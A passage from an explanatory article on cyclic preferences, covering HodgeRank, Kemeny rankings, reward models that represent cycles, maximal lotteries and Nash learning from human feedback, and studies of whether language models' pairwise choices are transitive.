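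The Kemeny ranking is also much harder to compute than the least-squares solution. The problem is *NP-hard*, even when combining just four people's rankings. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of options, and most computer scientists think that none exists. One exact method took Liu and colleagues 0.44 seconds for 18 options, but its running time slightly more than doubles with each extra option, so 40 options would take about seven weeks. The number of steps for least squares is proportional to the cube of the number of options, which is manageable for thousands of options.

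### Do consistent groups of preferences survive?

The pseudonymous forum writer niplav compared the two approaches as ways to repair an agent's preferences. Both start with a set of arrows from better options to worse ones, with no strengths. One method finds every complete ranking that requires adding or deleting as few arrows as possible, which means removing a minimum feedback arc set and filling in the missing preferences. The other gives every arrow a strength of 1, applies HodgeRank, and sorts the options by utility.

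HodgeRank and the fewest-edits method both leave a complete and consistent ranking unchanged. HodgeRank is fast and returns one ranking, possibly with ties. Finding the fewest edits is NP-hard and may give many rankings. If an agent has no preferences at all, every order is equally close, so ten options have 3,628,800 solutions.

The fewest-edits method preserved groups of already consistent preferences more often, on average, than the other method. For example, someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but inconsistent preferences about food in general. Ideally, a repair would leave their ranking of fruits unchanged, but neither method guarantees this. The comparison by niplav covered all graphs with up to five options and samples of graphs with six or seven. The samples were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

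Any repair that returns only a few rankings must sometimes lose preferences that were consistent among themselves. Suppose an agent's preferences form a stack of $n$ three-option cycles, and the agent prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. Choosing one preference from each cycle gives a consistent group, and there are $3^n$ such groups. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so it preserves at most $2^n$ of these groups. A method would therefore have to return at least $1.5^n$ rankings to preserve each group in at least one of them. For 30 cycles, or 90 options, that is more than 190,000 rankings.

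Another reasonable requirement is that if the agent prefers everything in one group to everything in another, the repaired ranking should place the whole first group above the second. niplav proved that the fewest-edits method satisfies this requirement and conjectured that HodgeRank does too, after finding no exceptions in any graph with up to five options or in random graphs with up to 13. But these tests gave every preference the same strength. With unequal strengths, HodgeRank can violate the requirement, as it did when A beat both B and C but still ranked second.

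### A case with a fast exact answer

Liu and colleagues prove that one class of cyclic preferences has a weighted Kemeny ranking that is easy to compute. In this class, each option has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

$$x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

We can draw each option as an arrow from the origin to the point $(x, y)$. The agent usually chooses $i$ over $j$ if the shorter turn from $i$'s arrow to $j$'s is anticlockwise. Three arrows of equal length, spaced a third of a turn apart, therefore form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where every $y$ is 1, because the formula then reduces to $x_i - x_j$. Other researchers had already used the two-coordinate model to predict cyclic choices.

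To score a proposed ranking, we lay the arrows end to end in its order and add a closing arrow from the end of the path back to its start. The strength that the ranking respects, minus the strength it reverses, equals twice the area inside this closed path (counting any part that runs clockwise as negative). The best ranking has the largest area, which occurs when the arrows are in order of direction and the path forms a convex polygon. So we can find it by sorting all the arrows by angle, including the closing one, and reading off the ranking from just after the closing arrow. For $n$ options this takes about $n \log n$ steps. With 18 options, this method was over 8,000 times faster than the exact general method, once the coordinates were known.

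Any three options fit the two-coordinate formula, but larger sets usually don't. For ten options, the formula has 17 numbers that can vary independently, while a full table of log odds has 45. The proof also requires every pair to have been compared. Liu and colleagues show that sorting by angle still finds the best ranking for data that nearly fit, as long as the part of the log odds that doesn't fit the formula is smaller in total than the gap in log-likelihood between the best ranking and the next best.

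They tested the method on language models' judgements of other models' answers, in sets of seven systems. In the 1,249 sets whose majorities contained a cycle, it came 44% closer than the Borda order to the best possible Kemeny score. That comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the Borda order isn't designed to maximise this score. Across all 3,600 sets, counting how many rivals each system beat did slightly better than the new method. With seven systems, the exact Kemeny ranking is easy to find anyway.

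Their simulations suggest that fitting the two coordinates first can also improve the ranking. With 14 options and 64 comparisons per pair, in 86% of cases it gave a better ranking than the exact Kemeny ranking of the raw percentages, which also fits the noise in the data. The true log odds in these simulations fitted the formula by construction, and the advantage depends on that.

### Preferences over a continuous space

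Options sometimes vary continuously, as wealth and security do. niplav describes a 2020 proposal by Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain to represent preferences over such options as a *vector field*. Each point is a possible situation, such as a certain level of wealth and security, and an arrow at that point shows which way the agent would like to move and how strongly.

If the preferences are consistent, a utility function fits the whole space like the height of a landscape, and every arrow points straight uphill. No utility function fits cyclic preferences, whose arrows may lead around in a circle. *Curl* measures how strongly the arrows rotate around a point, and plays the same role as the loop sum of a triangle. Aird and Shovelain proposed using the Helmholtz decomposition, a standard result in physics, to split the field into an uphill part and a circulating part, then keeping the uphill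 part.

At first they treated zero curl as enough to guarantee a utility function. A reader pointed out that this fails if the space has a hole. Suppose the arrows circle anticlockwise around the origin, with a length of 1 divided by the distance from it:

$$F(x,y) = \frac{(-y,\; x)}{x^2+y^2}.$$

The curl is zero at every point except the origin, where the field is undefined. But on any circle around the origin, the arrows point in the direction of travel, and one full trip gives a total gain of $2\pi$. If the origin is a combination that can't occur, an agent with these preferences has no curl anywhere and still has a cycle. This is the continuous version of the four options in a ring. In both cases the inconsistency runs around a gap, so checking small loops doesn't detect it.

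One practical problem with the proposal is that we observe preferences at only a few points, and many different fields will fit them. Another is that the best-fitting utility function can depend on the units, unless the original field was consistent. If we compare cars by weight and sportiness, for example, measuring weight in kilograms instead of pounds changes how much errors in the weight direction count, which may change the best fit.

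Removing the circulation may also be a mistake. Someone who wants to be at the seaside in summer and in the city in winter moves in a circle every year and gets what she wants each time.

### How much of the cyclic part is noise?

Least squares produces a cyclic part whenever the loop sums aren't exactly zero, and they almost never are with real data. Chance errors alone can make the cyclic part look large. With $n$ options, the $n-1$ adjustable differences in utility can account for only a fraction $2/n$ of purely random variation in the strengths, on average. If an agent tossed a coin for every answer about 20 options, and we asked about every pair equally often, we would expect about 90% of the squared strength to be cyclic. A high cyclic share may therefore mean that the agent has strong cyclic preferences or hardly any preferences at all.

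Okahara and colleagues estimate both parts in a single statistical model. The log odds for each pair are the sum of a difference in utility, a cyclic part and, optionally, a contribution from known features of that pair. The model starts by assuming that most of the cyclic part is close to zero, which keeps random errors from looking like cycles, but it allows large values where the data strongly support them.

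The result is a range of plausible values for each part instead of a single estimate. The same calculation gives the probability that the agent's choices satisfy weak or strong stochastic transitivity. If no full ranking is justified, the model can sort the options into ranked blocks without ordering the options within each block. It can also produce a graph with arrows only for preferences that are highly probable under the model, and the user can limit the expected share of arrows that point the wrong way.

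In simulations by Okahara and colleagues, the model recovered the different parts accurately, and its ranges contained the true values about as often as they should. They also applied it to two datasets on animal dominance, where it separated the cycles that known features could explain from those they couldn't. Unlike HodgeRank, the model assigns a strength to every pair of options, including pairs nobody has compared, so it has no harmonic piece. For those pairs, the division between utility and cycle depends partly on the starting assumption that cycles are small, and only new comparisons can test it.

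## Can a model keep the cycle, and what should it then choose?

A utility function can't represent a cycle because it gives each option a single number. HodgeRank measures the cyclic part of an agent's preferences, but only for pairs the agent has already compared. To predict cyclic preferences between new options, a model has to give each option several numbers. Such a model no longer ranks the options, so its user also needs a rule for choosing among them.

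### Options as arrows

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a *General Preference Model*, which gives each response to a prompt a vector. In the simplest version, the vector has two coordinates, and the log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

$$s(i,j) = x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

Liu and colleagues found a fast way to compute the Kemeny ranking for this formula. Zhang and colleagues train a language model to calculate the coordinates from the text of a response, so they can predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared. The product is *skew-symmetric*, so swapping $i$ and $j$ only changes its sign. The two predicted probabilities for a pair therefore add to 1.

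We can represent rock, paper and scissors with three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart.

| Option | $x$ | $y$ | Beats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | Scissors | 0.87 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 0.87 | Paper | 0.87 |
| Paper | −0.5 | −0.87 | Rock | 0.87 |

For example, rock's score against scissors is $1 \times 0.87 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.87$. This score is in log odds, so the model predicts that each option beats the next about 70% of the time.

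For arrows of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle between them. It can't exceed 1, which would cap every prediction at 73%. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a factor that the model calculates from the prompt. A factor of 2.5 would raise the 70% to about 90%.

Fixing the length of the arrows also limits which cycles the model can express. If three arrows of equal length form a cycle in the plane and two of the preferences are equally strong, the third must be less than twice as strong as either. Two coordinates therefore can't express the three-option example, where the log odds are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Four coordinates can, because the arrows can have different lengths in the first two and use the other two to reach the fixed total length. The model can give the other two a factor of zero, so they don't affect the preferences.

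With more coordinates, the model applies the formula to each pair of coordinates and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ coordinates are enough to reproduce any table of log odds for $k$ options.

A language model can also represent cycles by reading two responses together and predicting which one people would prefer. But it then has to read all 4,950 pairs to compare 100 responses, while the General Preference Model reads each response once and computes the preferences with simple arithmetic. The language model's prediction may also change when the responses swap places. Zhang and colleagues report that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem, but the predictions still depend heavily on order. However, reading two responses together may help a model detect that they contradict each other, which is harder when it summarises each one separately.

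### Adding a score to the arrows

A response can be better than every member of a cycle, as when three good summaries form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Two coordinates can't represent this. The arrows of all the summaries the fourth one beats must lie in the half of the plane anticlockwise from its own arrow, and arrows within half a plane have a definite order, so they can't form a cycle.

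Huang, Li and colleagues (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2026) prove a more general limitation. For any fixed number of coordinates, there is a set of options with cyclic preferences that the General Preference Model can't represent together with another option that beats them all. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which lets the number of coordinates grow with the number of options.

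The limitation depends on how many of the set's preferences the model has to reproduce. If it only has to reproduce those between neighbours in a cycle, four coordinates are enough for a cycle of any length. We can use the first two coordinates to space the members evenly around a circle, and the other two, with every $y$ set to 1, as a Bradley-Terry score that puts the extra option on top. The limitation matters only when the model must also reproduce a complicated pattern of preferences between non-neighbours.

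Huang and colleagues' solution, the *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model*, adds an ordinary score $r$ to the vector product:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

Here $v_i$ is option $i$'s vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix that makes the product skew-symmetric. Since the second term is bounded, a response with a high enough score beats every member of a cycle. But Huang and colleagues restrict the score to a fixed range to keep training stable, so this works only if the range is wide enough for the score to outweigh the vector term.

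The hybrid model uses an older formula. Chen and Joachims published the Blade-Chest model in 2016 to predict the winners of matches. As Makhijani and Ugander describe it, each player has a "blade" vector for attack, a "chest" vector for vulnerability, and a score, and one version combines these in the same way as the hybrid model. They also note that the Blade-Chest model improves only modestly on Bradley-Terry unless the vectors have many dimensions.

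Huang and colleagues present the score as the consistent part of people's preferences and the vector term as the cyclic part. This is correct only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, the vector term also favours some options overall, as a score would. In one of their trained models, the average vector was about $(0.13, -0.51)$, which has length 0.53, where each vector has length 1. They acknowledge that the vector term may contain some of the consistent part, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

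### Do better predictions come from real cycles?

Both models can learn cycles when the data contain them. Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly in each set, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No set of scores could have done much better, because scores can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

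Huang and colleagues then added a response that beat all three members of each cycle. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned which response was best, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned the best response faster than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and finished with higher accuracy. With only two coordinates, the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycles.

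The results on ordinary data are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues trained all the models on the same public preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. These are the average accuracies with two base models.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
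| General Preference Model, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 coordinates and a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 coordinates and a score | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid model beat the best alternative by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. But the benchmark only tests whether a model can separate good responses from bad ones. A Bradley-Terry model could do this perfectly by giving the good responses higher scores, so representing cycles can't directly improve a model's result. The vector term might still help indirectly, by absorbing cycles in the training data that would otherwise distort the scores or by giving the model more parameters to adjust.

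Minor design changes also produce differences of this size. Huang and colleagues removed one feature of the hybrid model at a time, such as the restriction on the score's range. The effect on average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58. The highest accuracy with Llama, 71.25%, came from a version without the fixed vector length.

Huang and colleagues emphasize the "Ties" category, where several responses are equally good. With Llama, the hybrid model scored 74.51% in this category, and the two alternatives each scored 73.53% at their best. All the scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that it has 102 questions and that the hybrid model got one more right than either alternative.

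Both groups also used their models to train chatbots. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of a reference system. After three rounds of training, chatbots trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons. But they also wrote longer answers, and after the benchmark corrected for length, their win rates were lower than those of the Bradley-Terry chatbots in all four. In one comparison, the correction reduced the General Preference Model chatbot's win rate from 45.6% to 36.1% and the Bradley-Terry chatbot's from 42.1% to 40.0%.

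In Huang and colleagues' main experiments, a chatbot trained with the Gemma-based hybrid model reached a corrected win rate of 44.75%. They weighted the score by 2, 1.71 and 1.58 in successive rounds, and the vector term, which represents cycles, by 0, 0.29 and 0.42. The win rate was 1.75 points higher than when both weights stayed at 1, so the improvement came from relying less on the vector term.

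A more direct test would ask real people to compare all three pairs in many sets of three responses, with each question asked more than once. If the General Preference Model predicted new answers better than Bradley-Terry did in the sets where people's preferences formed a cycle, it would be capturing something that scores cannot.

### Why cyclic models are harder to fit

We fit a model by adjusting its parameters to maximise the log-likelihood, which is minus the total logistic loss. Bradley-Terry's log-likelihood is *concave*, which means that for any two settings of the scores, the setting halfway between them has a log-likelihood at least as high as the average of theirs. It therefore has no separate peaks, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck on a lower one.

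Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model in which each option has its own parameters can't have this property if it allows cycles. A short proof averages the parameters around a cycle. Let $f(a,b)$ be the predicted chance of choosing an option with parameters $a$ over one with parameters $b$, and suppose that $\log f$ is concave. If $f(a,b)$, $f(b,c)$ and $f(c,a)$ are all above ½, let $m$ be the average of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The average of the three pairs $(a,b)$, $(b,c)$ and $(c,a)$ is then $(m,m)$, and concavity implies

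$$f(m,m) \ge \sqrt[3]{f(a,b)\,f(b,c)\,f(c,a)} > \tfrac12.$$

But two options with the same parameters each have a 50% chance of being preferred, so $f(m,m)$ must equal ½. The assumption that $\log f$ is concave is therefore false.

In the General Preference Model, for example, reversing every arrow leaves all the predictions unchanged because the two sign changes cancel, so the reversed arrows fit equally well. Halfway between the two fits, every arrow has length zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

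A computer that only moves uphill may therefore miss the best fit, depending on where it starts. A researcher can fit the model from several starting points and keep the best result, but a better one may still exist. The theorem matters most for small statistical models whose parameters are the scores themselves. When a neural network computes the scores, the log-likelihood is generally not concave in the network's weights, even for Bradley-Terry, so developers give up less by allowing cycles.

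One can keep concavity by giving each pair its own probability instead of giving each option its own parameters. The best-fitting probabilities are then the observed percentages. But this model can't predict anything about a pair nobody has compared.

### The lottery that nothing beats

Suppose a model has learned the three-option example exactly: A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 60%. Whichever single option the model picks, another usually beats it. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by choosing at random, with the probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average.

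We can find it with a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the first player receives the margin of her option over the other player's. If she names B and the other player names A, she loses 0.8. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing hers alone. Because the game treats both players alike and one player's gain is the other's loss, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some strategy does at least as well on average as any opponent's. That strategy is a maximal lottery.

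Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of choosing the three options. When all three are positive, the lottery must break even against each option:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & 0.2c - 0.8b = 0\\
\text{against B:}\quad & 0.8a - 0.2c = 0\\
\text{against C:}\quad & 0.2b - 0.2a = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

So $a = b$ and $c = 4a$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery chooses A and B one time in six each, and C two times in three. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*, so C gets the most because A's margin over B is the largest.

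This is surprising because A has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted score. The results differ because the rules rest on different assumptions about the alternatives.

| Strategy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Always choose C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

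If all three rivals are equally likely, and an option facing itself counts as half a win, A is the best choice. But an opponent who knew that we always chose A would always choose C. The lottery protects against this by choosing C most of the time. Only B beats C, and a small chance of A is enough to make B a poor reply, because B risks a heavy loss against A.

The lottery protects against the worst opponent, which makes sense in a game, but a chatbot's answer usually has no opponent. Someone who wants an answer that compares well with a typical alternative has reason to prefer A, whose average win rate is 10 points higher than the lottery's.

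Oddly, improving an option can also make the lottery choose it less often. If A improved until it beat B every time, its margin over B would rise from 0.8 to 1, and the lottery would choose A 14% of the time instead of 17%, although nobody had come to like A less. The probabilities also depend on the scale. If we used log odds instead of margins in the original example, C's probability would be 73% instead of 67%, because the large preference for A over B counts for more on that scale.

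### From voting to language models

The mathematician Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently and studied them in more detail in 1984. Both were interested in voting. If one candidate, the *Condorcet winner*, beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses that candidate. It only needs to randomise when there is no Condorcet winner. Researchers in several fields later rediscovered the idea, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls the lottery a "von Neumann winner". With a finite list of options, a computer can find the lottery quickly by linear programming.

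Brandl, Brandt and Seedig showed in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both *population-consistency* and *composition-consistency*. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Composition-consistency applies to variants, which are options that everyone ranks next to each other. It requires that adding variants doesn't change the probabilities of the other options, and that the variants divide their probability according to how people rank them among themselves. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves the result in a more general setting and shows that no rule without randomness can satisfy both population-consistency and a condition about variants weaker than composition-consistency.

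The condition about variants matters for chatbots because a dataset may contain many paraphrases of one answer. Suppose the three-option example contains five equally good versions of C instead of one. B beats each of them 60% of the time, so its average win rate rises from 35% to 52%, while A's falls from 65% to 48%. A reward model trained on every pair equally often would then rank B first. The maximal lottery would still choose A one time in six, B one time in six, and some version of C the rest of the time.

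Munos, Valko and colleagues applied the same game to training language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They replaced the reward model with a *preference model*, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one response to another. A chatbot's *policy* is the set of probabilities for the responses it might give, and they looked for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that this policy is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent pick either response with equal probability.

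A preference model keeps its predictions for each pair separate. In the three-option example, a reward model's ranking changed when B and C were compared more often. With enough data on every pair, a preference model would predict 90%, 60% and 60% however often each pair came up. With little data, it too would be less accurate about rare comparisons.

Munos and colleagues illustrate their approach with three types of people. The first prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. If 32% of people are of the first type and 34% are of each of the others, a chatbot that maximises the fitted score always gives response 1. If the first type grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33%, it always gives response 2. The equilibrium hardly changes, with the three responses given 34%, 34% and 32% of the time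 in the first case and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second.

They argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. That is true in this example, but a maximal lottery doesn't generally represent people in proportion to their numbers. If 51% prefer one of two responses, it always chooses that response, and if the share falls to 49%, it always chooses the other. A large minority may therefore get nothing it wants, just as with a reward model.

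### Three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that they trained to name a favourite colour. They invented groups of people with various rankings of red, green and blue, and sampled 2,048 comparisons from each group. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model and another by *self-play*, in which the model learns from how often each of its answers beats its others.

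The first group had the same rankings as the five people in the earlier colour example. The model trained on rewards learned to output red nearly every time, as the Borda counts predict, while the self-play model learned to output blue, the majority's favourite. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green from the options, the reward-trained model switched to blue and the self-play model continued to output blue.

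Another group had three equally common rankings that formed a Condorcet cycle. The self-play model output each colour about a third of the time. The model trained on rewards always output green, purely because of chance variation in training.

These results show that training can reproduce what the theory predicts in a very simple case. They are less informative about ordinary chatbots, which have an enormous number of possible answers. The self-play model also had an advantage, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues calculated the win rates directly from the comparisons instead of training a preference model. In real conversations, most pairs of responses have no comparisons, so a preference model would have to estimate the win rates, and its mistakes would affect the result.

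With so many possible answers, a single Condorcet winner is also unlikely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest considering the *Smith set*, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might consist of good summaries. People might disagree about which is best, but a majority would prefer any of them to any summary outside the set. The maximal lottery chooses only from the Smith set. This helps less if a long cycle links good and bad summaries, because the set then contains both.

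### Should a single agent choose at random?

A lottery is a familiar way to settle a disagreement between people, but it is less obvious why one person should toss a coin over her own preferences. The professor who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could use her preferences to avoid paying 20 dollars for a contract she already had, but not to choose between the three contracts. If we treat all her preferences as equally strong, the maximal lottery lets her choose by giving each contract a probability of one third, and it never chooses A minus 20 dollars.

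But once the lottery has picked A, she would still rather have C, so she has the same reason as before to accept C if the dean offers it. The lottery is unbeatable only before the draw, so she also needs a way to stick to the result, which is what the critics of money pumps and their opponents disagreed about.

Margins, like Bradley-Terry scores, also don't measure how much an agent cares. In the three-option example, the lottery chooses B one time in six, even though 90% of choices favour A over B. This hardly matters if B is just a worse joke than A, but B could be medical advice with a dangerous error that people notice only when they compare it with A. The lottery would then sometimes give that advice to someone who has nothing to compare it with. A rule that always chose A or always chose C would avoid this.

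A random answer also means that two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Such variety is welcome in a list of holiday ideas but harder to defend when the answer determines who gets a kidney. Developers could instead treat a cycle as a sign that the question leaves out information, such as which considerations matter to the user.

### What happens when the options change?

The lottery's choices in the three-option example depend heavily on what is available.

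| Available options | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| A and B | 100% | 0% | not available |
| B and C | not available | 100% | 0% |
| A and C | 0% | not available | 100% |

Removing B raises C from 67% to 100% and lowers A to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives, by which they mean that whether a group prefers one lottery to another depends only on how its members rank the options in those two lotteries. The lottery the group chooses from a larger set can still change when an option is removed. Their experiment with green didn't show this because blue was a Condorcet winner throughout.

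Any rule that follows the majority in every pair has the same problem. It chooses A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C. If it chooses A when all three are available, removing B makes it switch to C, and a similar removal changes its choice if it starts with B or C. This dependence comes from the cycle, so a rule can avoid it only by overruling a majority in some pair. A maximal lottery does at least remain maximal when we remove an option that it never chooses.

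*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls this property agenda consistency and recommends maximal lotteries partly for that reason. But it compares a known list of AI agents, and a developer who trains a chatbot doesn't have a complete list of possible answers. If training never produces a response that would beat the current favourites, the result may be far from the true maximal lottery, and the developer couldn't tell from the data.

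### Can training settle down?

Cycles can also prevent training from settling on a policy. Suppose a chatbot in the three-option example mostly gives answer A. Since C beats A, training makes C more common. Once the chatbot mostly gives C, training favours B, and then A again. The policy can keep circling the maximal lottery without reaching it.

Several methods avoid this by averaging the policies from all training rounds. Both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average approaches an equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. In their main experiments with chatbots, they report only three rounds and evaluate the policy after each one, so the theorems offer little assurance about those chatbots.

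To use the average policy, a developer has to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. Storing many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used this method in their colour experiments, which ran for 30 rounds. They also made 10% of each training batch an even mixture of the three colours, so that the model kept producing all three. A developer can't easily include every possible answer to an open question in this way.

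Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, to avoid storing old versions. At each step, the model competes against a mixture of its current and original policies, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original. They prove that the latest policy itself converges to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable probability, which isn't true of a neural network. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) mentions a newer algorithm, EGPO, whose latest policy also converges.

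A second benefit of the penalty is that it gives a game exactly one equilibrium, where there could otherwise be several (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026). This equilibrium is generally a compromise between a maximal lottery and the original model, so an answer may be common partly because the original model already gave it a high probability. Weakening the penalty brings the equilibrium closer to a maximal lottery, but also makes the circling harder to suppress.

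## Do language models have transitive preferences?

Researchers have two reasons for asking language models to make pairwise choices. Some want to know what a model appears to value, so they describe two outcomes and ask which it would prefer. Others use the model as a judge and ask it to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A model could be consistent at one task and not the other. In both cases, "prefers" means only that the model picks one option more often than the other.

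### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, swapped the outcomes and asked again, then calculated the percentage of all answers that favored each outcome.

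The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so software chose which ones to ask about. It began with a random selection, fitted utilities, and then picked new pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few earlier questions. The fit was a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own variance $\sigma^2$ as well as its own average utility $\mu$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

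The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. The chance that a randomly drawn triple of outcomes formed a cycle also fell with model size, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss.

Part of that fall may reflect growing decisiveness rather than more transitive preferences. Suppose a small model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 65% of the time. Its usual choices are transitive, but if it is asked about each pair once, its answers form a cycle 23% of the time. A model with the same ranking that makes each of these choices 99% of the time forms a cycle 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models were more decisive.

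The outcomes also vary enormously. Few triples drawn from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids are close calls, and Tversky had to space his gambles carefully to find any cycles in people. (The software did favour pairs with similar utilities, which may have made the triples harder than average.)

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) applied the same kind of fit to seven newer models and four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes. The outcomes were saving some number of people of a given religion in one list, people of a given nationality in another, and animals of a given species in a third. The fourth list contained political policies. For each model and list, they held out 5% of the pairs, fitted utilities to a selection of the others, and used those utilities to predict the held-out choices.

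| List | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Religions | 98.6% |
| Animals | 93.7% |
| Countries | 93.4% |
| Policies | 92.1% |

The average over all 28 fits was 94.4%, and the lowest was 88.9%. Some of the questions were easy because, when two outcomes involved the same religion, country or species, the models nearly always ranked saving more above saving fewer. Predicting that a model would rather save 1,000 Buddhists than one is a weak test of a utility function. The policies had no numbers attached, and their average was the lowest, though still high. Zhou and Ackerman add that the choices passed transitivity checks.

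### How a good fit can hide cycles

If one ranking matches 94.4% of an agent's choices, we can work out a limit on how common cycles are. Every cycle of three options contains at least one pair that the ranking gets wrong. With $n$ options, each pair belongs to $n-2$ triples, so

$$\text{share of triples that are cyclic} \;\le\; 3 \times \text{share of pairs ranked wrongly}.$$

Here, at most about 17% of triples could be cyclic. If the wrong pairs were scattered at random, about 5% would be. If the wrong pairs mostly involved options close together in the ranking, the share could be far lower, because reversing a pair creates a cycle only with options ranked between the two.

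Suppose an agent's options fall into ranked groups of three. The agent prefers every option in a higher group to every option in a lower one, but its preferences within each group form a cycle. Every option is then part of a cycle, yet the agent can still seem almost perfectly consistent overall.

| | 9 options | 150 options |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 36 | 11,175 |
| Pairs within a group | 9 | 150 |
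| Pairs that the best ranking gets right | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when predicting one omitted pair from the rest | 75% | 98.7% |
| Triples that are cyclic | 3 of 84 | 50 of 551,300 |

A utility function can predict an agent's choices accurately even when every option belongs to a cycle. Suppose 150 options fall into 50 groups of three. The agent ranks the groups consistently, but within each group it always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Only about one in 11,000 of all possible triples is cyclic, and a fitted utility function predicts omitted choices with 98.7% accuracy. All its errors are on pairs within a group. If the choice of A over B is omitted, the other two choices put B above C and C above A, so the function wrongly predicts B over A.

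High accuracy on a varied list is good evidence that a model separates very good outcomes from very bad ones. To find out whether its preferences contain cycles, we need to compare options that are close in value.

### Falling short of strong transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used more uniform sets of options. Seven open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters compared every pair of options within each of four sets of 50. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the pedestrian a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers asked each question in four wordings and both orders, and labeled the options with random letters.

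Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If the condition requires a model to choose A over C at least 90% of the time and the model does so only 70% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. They averaged the shortfalls over all triples, then simulated how large the average would be if each choice probability depended only on the gap between the two options' Borda counts.

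The real shortfall was larger than chance could easily explain for nearly every model and task, even when each combination of wording and order was analysed separately. These are the typical excess shortfalls from the separate analyses, in percentage points.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
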